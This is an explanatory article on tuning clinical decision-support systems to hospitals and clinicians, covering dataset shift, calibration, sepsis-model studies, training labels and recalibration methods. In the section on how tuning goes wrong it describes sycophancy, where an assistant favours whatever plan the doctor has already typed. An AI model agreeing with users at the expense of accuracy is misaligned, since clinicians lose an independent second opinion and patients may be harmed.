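# Adapting AI decision-support systems to clinicians and hospitals: how tuning fails and how trust is lost

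## What it means to adapt decision support to clinicians and hospitals

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score, a suggested order or a written answer about a particular patient. The clinician still makes the decision. Earlier systems mostly followed fixed rules to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, calculate doses, or raise an alarm when a measurement crossed a threshold (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*). Many newer systems learn from patient records instead, and some write prose. Adapting such a system means changing what it calculates or shows so that its advice fits the hospital that runs it or the clinician who reads it.

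US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration, which enforces those rules, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat an individual patient.

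### Four kinds of system

A seventy-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. Her doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the system shows an alert, a box on the screen warning that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. If the doctor closes the box and keeps the order, that is an override, a decision to dismiss the system's advice or act against it.

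The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, scores every adult patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's report that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. If the score rose for the woman with the cough, a nurse might come to her bed sooner.

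An order or treatment recommender proposes a specific action, such as giving a particular antibiotic at a particular dose and taking blood cultures before the first dose. A language-model assistant answers questions in prose. For example, a doctor might describe a case and ask whether to stop warfarin during an antibiotic course. Unlike the output of a drug-interaction rule, the answer can depend on how she phrased the question and on any opinion she has already given.

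### Tuning to a site and tuning to a user

Site tuning fits a system to one hospital's patients, records or ways of working. All four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied had fine-tuned the sepsis model, updating its parameters using data from their own past patients, before they switched it on.

User tuning adjusts what a system shows or tells an individual clinician to match her past behaviour or stated preferences. One form is alert suppression, in which the system withholds an alert because it predicts that the clinician will ignore it. For example, a hospital might stop showing the warfarin warning to a doctor who has closed it thirty times. An assistant that has stored a doctor's preference for short answers and cautious treatment is also tuned to her.

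A hospital can check site tuning against outcomes, such as the number of patients who developed sepsis. The easiest measure of user tuning, by contrast, is whether the clinician accepts the advice, and acceptance is poor evidence that the advice was right. Concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches what clinicians chose, has the same weakness.

*Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science* distinguishes locked models, which always give the same output for the same input, from adaptive models, which keep learning in use and so may give a different output next year. A model can be both tuned to a site and locked. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the Epic model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group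 in Massachusetts, then kept it unchanged while it scored patients from March to August 2024.

Regulators tend to push makers towards locking their models. China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. European device rules do not explicitly provide for self-learning algorithms, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that makers may therefore lock their models. Locking makes a system easier to evaluate, but it does not stop the training data from going out of date. For this reason, *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that locked algorithms are not inherently safer.

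### Why hospitals tune

Hospitals adapt decision support because clinicians dismiss many of the alerts that an untuned system shows them, and because hospitals differ more than an outsider might guess.

The first difference between hospitals is their patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centres.

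Clinicians can record similar patients differently. In one example, the share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A change in software can also affect a model. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its data-management system.

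Treatments and their order and timing also vary from place to place, and a model can learn these habits without anyone intending it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a system that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a score of 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases that matched on age, pain and similar patient variables, the score fell to 0.67. When the cases also matched on scanner type and order priority, it fell to 0.52, because much of the system's apparent skill had come from information about how the hospital handled its patients.

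### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, define it with probabilities. Write X for a patient's findings and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) depends on P(X), how common each kind of patient is, and on P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the findings. Either can change. In the logistic models that they simulate, the chance of the outcome follows from

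log-odds of Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ

where β₀ sets the overall level of risk and each other β is the weight of one finding.

Case-mix shift is a change in P(X) alone. The hospital sees different patients, but a patient with given findings runs the same risk as before. Van Calster and colleagues report on 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median ranking score fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from differences in the patients. The new data came mostly from clinical trials, whose participants resemble one another and are therefore harder to rank.

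In event-rate shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent among patients with the same findings, which corresponds to a change in the intercept, β₀. In the simulations, about 10% of patients had the outcome in one population, and about 20% did in another whose β₀ was 0.9 higher. APACHE III-j, a model built on American patients to predict death in intensive care, is a plausible clinical example. It overestimated the risk for Japanese patients more than twofold, and its accuracy improved after researchers recalibrated it on Japanese data.

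Predictor–outcome association shift is a change in the weights, so the same finding predicts the outcome more or less strongly than it did before. The clearest example in the list by Finlayson and colleagues is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, but newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in a variety of conditions. A model trained on the old test will therefore overestimate the chance of a heart attack when the new test is positive. Correcting β₀ alone will not fix this, and it did poorly in simulations by Elayan and colleagues when the associations had shifted.

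Hospitals rarely change in only one way at a time. In US veterans' hospitals, the rate of hospital-acquired kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012, while the patient population became older and more patients had diabetes or a history of cancer. Such changes can lead to model errors that look modest or serious depending on whom they affect. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 intensive-care patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010.

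### Ranking patients and estimating risk

A model can rank patients by risk well but estimate the size of those risks poorly. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not, and the usual measure is the AUROC, the 0.5-to-1 scale in the examples above. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Here are two models' predictions for ten invented patients, two of whom developed sepsis.

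| Patient | Developed sepsis | Risk by model A | Risk by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 45% | 90% |
| 2 | no | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | no | 35% | 70% |
| 4 | yes | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | no | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | no | 10% | 20% |
| 7 | no | 8% | 16% |
| 8 | no | 6% | 12% |
| 9 | no | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | no | 2% | 4% |
| Total cases | 2 | 2.0 expected | 4.0 expected |

For the AUROC, pair each patient who developed sepsis with each who did not, which makes 16 pairs, and count the pairs in which the sick patient has the higher risk. Patient 1 wins all eight comparisons. Patient 4 wins six and loses to patients 2 and 3. The AUROC is 14/16, or about 0.88, and it is the same for both models because doubling every number leaves the order alone. Calibration separates them. Model A's risks add up to two cases, the number that occurred, and model B's add up to four. If the hospital treats everyone above 15%,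 model A sends five patients for treatment and model B sends seven. (Ten patients are enough for the arithmetic only. Van Calster and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group.)

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, showed the same pattern as model B when used in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start of the period 2001–2011, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, while actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while actual mortality was 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

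Some scores are not probabilities. At Mass General Brigham, a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and at a cut-off of 9, about 11% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Scores also don't carry over from one hospital to the next. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, and the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A patient with a score of 25 would count as high-risk at Michigan but not at Emory, even though both had tuned the model to their own records.

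### Trust and reliance

Adapting a system helps patients only if clinicians act on its advice. Trust is a clinician's belief that a system is dependable, and reliance is following its advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They also describe appropriate reliance, in which the clinician follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice. Trust makes reliance more likely, but a clinician may still follow a system she doubts when she is tired, or ignore one she trusts when she is confident in her own judgment.

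Surveys suggest that more clinicians use AI than trust it. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and its *Clinician of the Future 2026* reports that 49% use AI for work. That share had risen from 26% to 48% a year earlier, according to *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* (2025), but has barely changed since. Only 37% call AI tools trustworthy, as Rai reports in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* (2026). If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 12% of respondents use AI for work but do not call AI tools trustworthy.

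Trust varies widely by country, from 19% in the United States and 21% in the United Kingdom to 49% in China and 54% in Japan. In the 2025 survey, China also had the highest use, and the United States and the United Kingdom the lowest, so trust and use seem to rise together across countries. The same pattern does not hold across professions. *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026) reports lower AI use among nurses (41%) than doctors (57%), yet the main report finds nurses more positive about AI's trustworthiness.

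In these figures, "AI for work" covers literature searches and patient leaflets as well as decisions about a patient. Of the users, 56% frequently or always use general tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 34% for tools made for clinical use. Elsevier sells clinical decision tools, so it has a commercial interest in that comparison. Use can also grow while the share of users stays flat. In a smaller American survey, which Fierce Healthcare describes in *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026), the share of physicians who use AI several times a day rose from 10% to 38% in a year.

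### How tuning goes wrong

Tuning can fail because clinical practice changes after the system has learned from it. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. Such a model relies partly on signs of doctors' concern, so if the hospital then adds the test to a routine order set, risk scores may go up although no patient is sicker. Changes in payment can have a similar effect. After the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. A score that prompts effective treatment also prevents some of the events it predicted, which makes its predictions look too high.

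Recalibration lag is the time between a change in evidence or practice and the system's correction for it. The corrected version may be better on average but still fail on cases that clinicians had learned to rely on the old one for. Update compatibility is the degree to which the new version stays right on the cases the old version got right.

Tuning can also fail because users find out that the advice was shaped to suit them or someone else. The doctor with the warfarin patient might learn that her assistant tends to favor whatever plan she has already typed. This is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Or she might learn that the recommender lists one antibiotic first because the hospital has a purchasing contract for it. The antibiotic may still be a good choice, but she had been treating the system's agreement as a second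 opinion, which is useful only if the system could have disagreed. Once she doubts that it could, she has reason to discount its sound advice too, and she may have no way to tell which advice is sound.

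## Choosing what the system learns from: patient outcomes or clinicians' decisions

Tuning starts from past cases, each with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. For the woman with the fever and the cough, the hospital's records show whether she developed sepsis, whether her doctor ordered blood cultures, and whether the doctor closed the alert about her antibiotic. A model could learn to predict any of these labels, and the three predictions would look much alike on a screen.

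An outcome label records what happened to the patient, such as death in hospital or kidney injury. It suits a warning system, which is useful only if it can detect danger that the clinician has missed. But outcomes also depend on the care patients were getting when the hospital collected the data. If a patient recovered because nurses gave her fluids early, the record shows a good outcome, and the model learns that patients like her are at low risk.

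A behaviour label records what a clinician did, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic. It suits tasks that require predicting the clinician's next step, such as filling an order screen in advance or forecasting tomorrow's demand for scans. Hospitals have enormous numbers of these labels because their software stores every order. However, a model trained on them reproduces local habits, including bad ones.

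An acceptance label records whether the clinician followed earlier advice. Training on this label can help a hospital cut interruptions, but it makes the model depend on what clinicians already think of the system.

A hospital that wants a warning system should therefore choose an outcome label, but clinicians' decisions can still enter the model through its inputs.

### Clinicians' suspicion in the inputs

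Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could predict outcomes if it saw almost nothing except what clinicians did. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A hospital bill lists actions and supplies: two troponin tests, a chest X-ray, an aspirin tablet. It contains no test results, no vital signs and no notes. The authors call such data clinician-initiated, meaning that an entry exists because a clinician decided on something. (The order for an unusual test is clinician-initiated, but its result is not, since the result depends on the patient's body.)

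The models used the patient's demographic details, the charges from the first calendar day, and some facts about the admission, such as its urgency and the admitting doctor's specialty. The authors compared them with a published benchmark that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
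| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing models performed this well despite several disadvantages. They had roughly 100 events per admission, while the benchmark had over 200,000 data points per patient. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., they had only half an hour of data, while the benchmark had 24 hours. The benchmark's developers had also tuned it to two hospitals, whereas each billing model had to work for all 973.

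A model given no blood pressure readings can still predict death because most of its information about how ill a patient is has passed through a clinician's judgment. Someone examined the patient, became worried and ordered something, and the order appeared on the bill. The hour of a test can reveal that worry even when the result is normal. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count had, on average, better three-year survival than patients whose count was normal but was tested at an unusual hour.

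The authors conclude that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that the full-record models may also owe much of their accuracy to clinicians' decisions. This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. The full-record models may have used blood pressures and laboratory values that happen to overlap with the information in clinicians' orders. The gap for death is also larger than it looks. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 ranks 11% of patient pairs the wrong way round, against 5% at 0.95. The authors also couldn't tell which charges came from suspicion and which from routine. Their safest conclusion is that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should predict better than a model based on clinicians' actions alone.

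In a second experiment, a model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the model trained on all patients. The researchers suggest that the same order means different things in different illnesses, so a general model has to learn more of doctors' habits. This may also explain why hospitals have to retrain models that worked elsewhere, since doctors' habits differ more between hospitals than diseases do.

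Such a model can mislead the doctor whose suspicion it reflects. Suppose she orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition, and the result is normal. She rules the condition out, but the score stays high because she ordered the test. If she mistakes the score for independent evidence, she may order more tests to find out what is wrong. This matters little to a manager estimating how many nurses the ward will need tonight, and the authors recommend these models for that kind of planning.

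### What happens when lactate becomes routine

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Doctors order lactate for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Sepsis is therefore present in 40 of the 135 patients with an order (about 30%) and 10 of the 865 without one (about 1%). A model whose only input is whether lactate was ordered learns these two risks.

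The hospital then adds lactate to the blood tests that every patient gets on arrival. Nobody's health has changed.

| | Lactate on suspicion | Lactate for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate order | 135 | 1,000 |
| Model's risk for a patient with an order | 30% | 30% |
| Patients with an order who have sepsis | 30% | 5% |
| Sepsis cases the model predicts in total | 50 | 296 |
| Sepsis cases that occur | 50 | 50 |
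| AUROC (tied pairs count half) | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model now predicts six times too many cases and cannot rank patients by risk. Recalibration fixes only the first fault. If the hospital lowers the intercept until the predictions add up to 50, every patient gets a risk of 5%, which is correct on average but doesn't help clinicians tell which patients are at higher risk.

A real sepsis model has dozens of inputs, so it would lose less accuracy, and how much less depends on the weight it gives to the lactate order. A model that used the lactate result would perform better, since it would now have a result for every patient. It would still need checking, because it was trained on results from patients whose doctors were already worried, and a high lactate is less likely to mean sepsis in an unselected patient.

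Developers can estimate this dependence before they switch a model on. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. A hospital could similarly retrain its model without any input that records whether staff ordered a test, then compare the two versions.

### Sepsis scores before anyone has suspected sepsis

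If a sepsis score depends on clinicians' suspicion, it should perform worse in the hours before they suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which used antibiotics as an input. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The researchers treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a clinician had recognised sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. A lactate test was the most common first order.

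They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. The last two columns use Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

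When only the earliest predictions were used, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients. Kamran and colleagues think this helps explain why another group found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the model was in use.

Part of the fall occurs because predicting earlier is harder. The typical sepsis record held 79 orders by the time the patient met the criteria but only 22 when the first suspicious order appeared. The study also used each patient's highest score, and a stay cut off after a few hours has fewer chances to produce a high one. To separate the causes, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier accounts for that fall of 0.09, dependence on clinicians would account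 for about 0.06 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15. This is a rough estimate from one hospital, but it is much smaller than the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 suggests.

Epic's second version does much better on this kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cut-off time back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order at four health systems, and the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the model detected, the median warning time before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

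Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran's method at Mass General Brigham, where clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced their orders. Under Sepsis-3, the international definition that the model had learned from, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and no lower before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it was 0.75 before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not lose significant accuracy when they looked only at the time before clinical recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the lactate result, because a lactate order was often the first sign that clinicians at Michigan suspected sepsis. The lactate result is also hard to interpret, because the average precision of the alerts rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Precision depends on how common sepsis is, so restricting the analysis to the time before the lactate order may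 also have changed which patients were compared.

The second version is clearly better than the first, but it isn't clear why. Epic replaced a regression formula with a set of decision trees and added site tuning, and the newer studies use a different definition of sepsis from Kamran's. The inputs also still include treatment, as Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among them. A hospital with the second version should still run the lactate test on its own data, ideally before lactate measurement becomes routine there, because after that the first lactate order will no longer show when anyone suspected sepsis.

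### Outcome labels that depend on clinicians

No single laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers define it from medical records. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient needs signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Infection is suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as not having had it. A warning system most needs to find these missed patients, but neither its training data nor its evaluation data includes them as sepsis cases.

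The definition can also make a system already in use look more accurate than it is. An alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model was introduced. This is some evidence against a large effect, but all four health systems had already been using the older version's alerts, which could have raised the historical rates too.

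A model that predicted the sepsis label perfectly could also prompt treatment too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the second Epic model's median warning came 3.4 hours before that point. On those figures, a typical alert would arrive more than three hours after the time the clinicians recommended. Clinicians on real wards would probably act later than the study suggests, since a doctor reading a short case description has the relevant facts in front of her and no other patients waiting.

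Diagnosis codes make worse labels than the Sepsis-3 definition in one respect, because they usually don't show when the patient became ill. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders typically assign them after discharge, for payment, and may record too much or too little. Codes also change with coding policy. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that this is why calibration shifted in its delirium and sepsis models, whose labels came from codes. The kidney-injury label came from laboratory values, which should be steadier, but the study did not test this explanation. A laboratory label still depends on someone having ordered the test.

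Codes do even more damage as inputs. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the codes from the same admission. Their models reached AUROCs of about 0.97, better than published models that used far more information. Cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the strongest predictors. A superficial injury to the cornea was a more surprising one. They guess that staff record this injury only when the patient has nothing worse, so the code marks a patient who is doing well.

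None of these codes would have been final while the patient was still in the hospital. Yet Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 published models that predicted events within a single admission, all built on a public database from one Boston hospital, and found that 37 used such codes, even though the database's documentation warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues advise fixing the moment of prediction first, then using only data that the record system had stored by that moment.

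### Learning from past orders

Order recommenders deliberately use clinicians' decisions as the label. The usual alternative to a recommender is the order set, a list of tests and treatments that a hospital committee writes for a common situation, such as admission for pneumonia. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, trained a neural network on Stanford inpatient records to predict which of 1,639 possible orders a clinician would place in the next 24 hours. The training data came from before 2011 and the test data from after 2011.

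The researchers looked at occasions when a clinician had ordered something from an order set, and treated every item in the set as a suggestion. They then set ClinicNet's threshold so that both methods caught about the same share of the orders clinicians went on to place, 47% for ClinicNet and 46% for the order sets. Precision, the share of suggested items that clinicians ordered, was about 32% for ClinicNet and 15% for the order sets.

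Like concordance, precision here measures agreement with clinicians, not benefit to patients. If a committee puts a worthwhile test on the pneumonia order set and most doctors skip it, the order set's precision falls, and a recommender that has learned to leave the test out scores higher. Committees often write order sets to change what doctors do, so it is strange to grade them by how well they match current practice. Wang and colleagues accept that past decisions are not a true gold standard, but say that expert review of so many decisions would be largely infeasible. Learned order patterns also go out of date as practice changes.

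There is still a good case for learning from pooled practice. Order sets go out of date too, and somebody has to revise them by hand. They also include many items that a given patient may not need. If clinicians leave 85 of every 100 listed items unordered, many of those items are probably unnecessary for the patient in question, and listing them may prompt unnecessary tests. Pooling also removes a lot of individual error. If each doctor has a one in ten chance of forgetting a kidney test before prescribing a risky drug, the model can still learn to suggest the test from the nine in ten cases where doctors order it. It can then remind a tired junior doctor at night of what her colleagues usually remember.

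The reply works for mistakes that doctors make separately but not for mistakes they share, since a hospital where everyone overuses an antibiotic will train a recommender that suggests it to everyone. A hospital can't tell from precision and recall which kind of mistake it has. It needs to look at patient outcomes or compare its habits with current guidelines, and the ClinicNet study did neither.

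Wang and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the model predicts which existing order set the clinician will want. The committee still controls the contents of the order sets, and the model only affects when they are offered. Averaged over possible thresholds, the model's precision was 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a simple ranking by how often clinicians used each set for the patient's admission diagnosis. The compromise limits the harm from clinicians' bad habits, but the model still favours order sets they would have chosen over ones they tend to overlook.

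A hospital could look for oversights by comparing a model of clinicians' behaviour with a model of the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a CT scan for a suspected clot in the lungs. One model estimates the patient's risk from what the doctor does after the scan, and another estimates it from the image. If the first estimate is low and the second is high, either the doctor has missed a clot or the image model is wrong, and someone should look at the scan again.

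## Fitting a system to one hospital

Most hospitals buy a model whose maker has already chosen the label and the training cases. The hospital can still decide how much of the model to change before clinicians see its scores. The smallest change is setting a new alert threshold, and the largest is training a new model on only the hospital's own records. Larger changes need more data and tie the system more closely to the hospital as it was when it collected the data.

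### Why models fail at another hospital

In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model for diagnosing disease from symptoms. It was less accurate on patients from other sites, a problem called transport failure. Researchers who compared three sites attributed this to differences in how often patients with a given disease had a given symptom. Twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic program on one site's data that would work at others.

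Sometimes the developers have made a mistake and overfitted the model, which means it has learned chance patterns in its training data that no other hospital will share. Two hospitals may also use different codes or units for the same laboratory test, so the model receives a wrong value or none. Or users may ask a question the model can't answer. A 1997 model predicted which pneumonia patients would survive with usual hospital care, but the researchers wanted to know who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma did well in hospital because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, so the model's low risk estimate would have been dangerously wrong for a patient with asthma who stayed at home.

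Other differences come from the hospitals themselves. Diet, genes and medication vary between populations, so diseases do too. Some diseases have subtypes that are harder to predict, and a model will be less accurate at a hospital with more of those patients. Most importantly, a model learns each hospital's testing habits, including which doctor ordered a test and whether the laboratory ran it on a weekend.

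A developer could try to remove every pattern of this kind, but the model would probably lose much of its accuracy, because local habits affect almost everything in a medical record. The patterns also contain useful information, such as who ordered a scan and why, which a radiologist wants to know. It isn't clear how much of the failure at new hospitals comes from developers' mistakes and how much from real differences between hospitals, but developers can fully control only their mistakes.

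A hospital can respond in four ways:

| Method | What the hospital needs | What can improve | What the system then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Local scores and outcomes | The balance between missed cases and false alerts | The local rate of the condition, and enough staff to answer the alerts |
| Recalibration | Local scores and outcomes | The size of the predicted risks | The outcome rate in the period sampled |
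| Fine-tuning | Local records and access to the model's internal weights | Ranking, as well as the size of the risks | Local habits of testing and treatment, plus the maker's original model |
| Training from scratch | Many local records, computing power and skilled staff | Ranking and risks, with nothing carried over from elsewhere | Local habits, and the staff who maintain the model |

### Choosing a new alert threshold

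Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have a condition. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90 of every 100 patients without the condition unflagged. Two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, use it at the same threshold.

| | 10% have the condition | 3% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 30 |
| True alerts | 80 | 24 |
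| False alerts | 90 | 97 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 47% | 20% |

At the second hospital, four out of five alerts are false, although the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Raising the threshold would remove some false alerts, but the model would then miss more patients. To bring the share of true alerts back to 47% at the same sensitivity, the hospital would need a specificity of about 97%. No threshold on the current model can achieve both, so the hospital would need a model that ranks patients better.

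The share of alerts that are correct depends on the system's specificity as well as on how common the condition is. Wong and colleagues compared four health systems at thresholds that each caught 60% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis, and 13% of flagged patients had it. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had a sepsis rate of only 1.8%, yet 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, because specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, about 6% of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis. A hospital therefore can't calculate its share of true alerts from its own sepsis rate and another hospital's results.

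A single hospital may need more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all encounters, but the best threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. Even at 18, the model would have flagged 36% of those admissions.

### Recalibrating the scores

A new threshold leaves every score as it was. Logistic recalibration changes the scores with two numbers:

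new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients' data, predicting the outcome from the model's original log-odds alone.

The intercept, a, corrects the overall level of risk. If b is 1 and a is −0.81, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 10%, and a risk of 50% becomes 31%. The slope, b, corrects the spread. A model that gives high-risk patients risks that are too high, and low-risk patients risks that are too low, needs a b below 1. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a risk of 80% falls to 67% and a risk of 5% rises to 19%. A b above 1 moves predictions further apart. (When b isn't 1, the two numbers set the average risk together, so a alone no longer shows whether the model overestimates.)

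Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, and so doesn't change the AUROC, as long as the slope b is positive. It therefore works well when the new hospital differs only in how common the outcome is. It doesn't help when troponin tests become more sensitive or lactate tests become routine, because patients then need to be ranked differently.

Estimating two numbers takes far less data than fitting a whole model, but the hospital still needs enough patients who had the outcome. If 3% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs data from more than 3,000 patients to reach even 100 cases, the low end of Van Calster and colleagues' rule of thumb. It will also have to re-estimate the two numbers as its outcome rate changes.

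### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Fine-tuning adjusts the internal weights of the maker's model using local cases, so it can correct how much the model relies on a single finding. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested it on detecting COVID-19 from emergency patients' records at four NHS trusts, which are organisations that run public hospitals in England. They took a small neural network trained at one trust and used it at another unchanged, with a new threshold, or after fine-tuning, and compared the results with those of a model trained on each trust's own data. Three of the trusts had more than 10,000 patients each, and the fourth had 1,177.

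| Method | Average AUROC at the three larger trusts | Average AUROC at the smallest trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, or with a new threshold | 0.860–0.869 | 0.915 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.870–0.889 | 0.925 |
| Trained on the trust's own data | 0.878–0.902 | 0.902 |

The larger trusts did slightly better with their own models, while the smallest did better with a fine-tuned one. That would make sense if a small hospital has too few cases to train a good model alone, but the smallest trust's results are too uncertain to confirm it. The gains in AUROC were small, and changing the threshold made a bigger difference to the number of cases caught. The target sensitivity was 85%, and the unchanged models averaged between 67% and 86%, depending on the trust. With new thresholds, the range was 79% to 88%, about the same as with fine-tuning. Catching more cases with the same model generally means more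 false alarms, but adjusting the threshold is a sensible first step for a hospital with little data or expertise.

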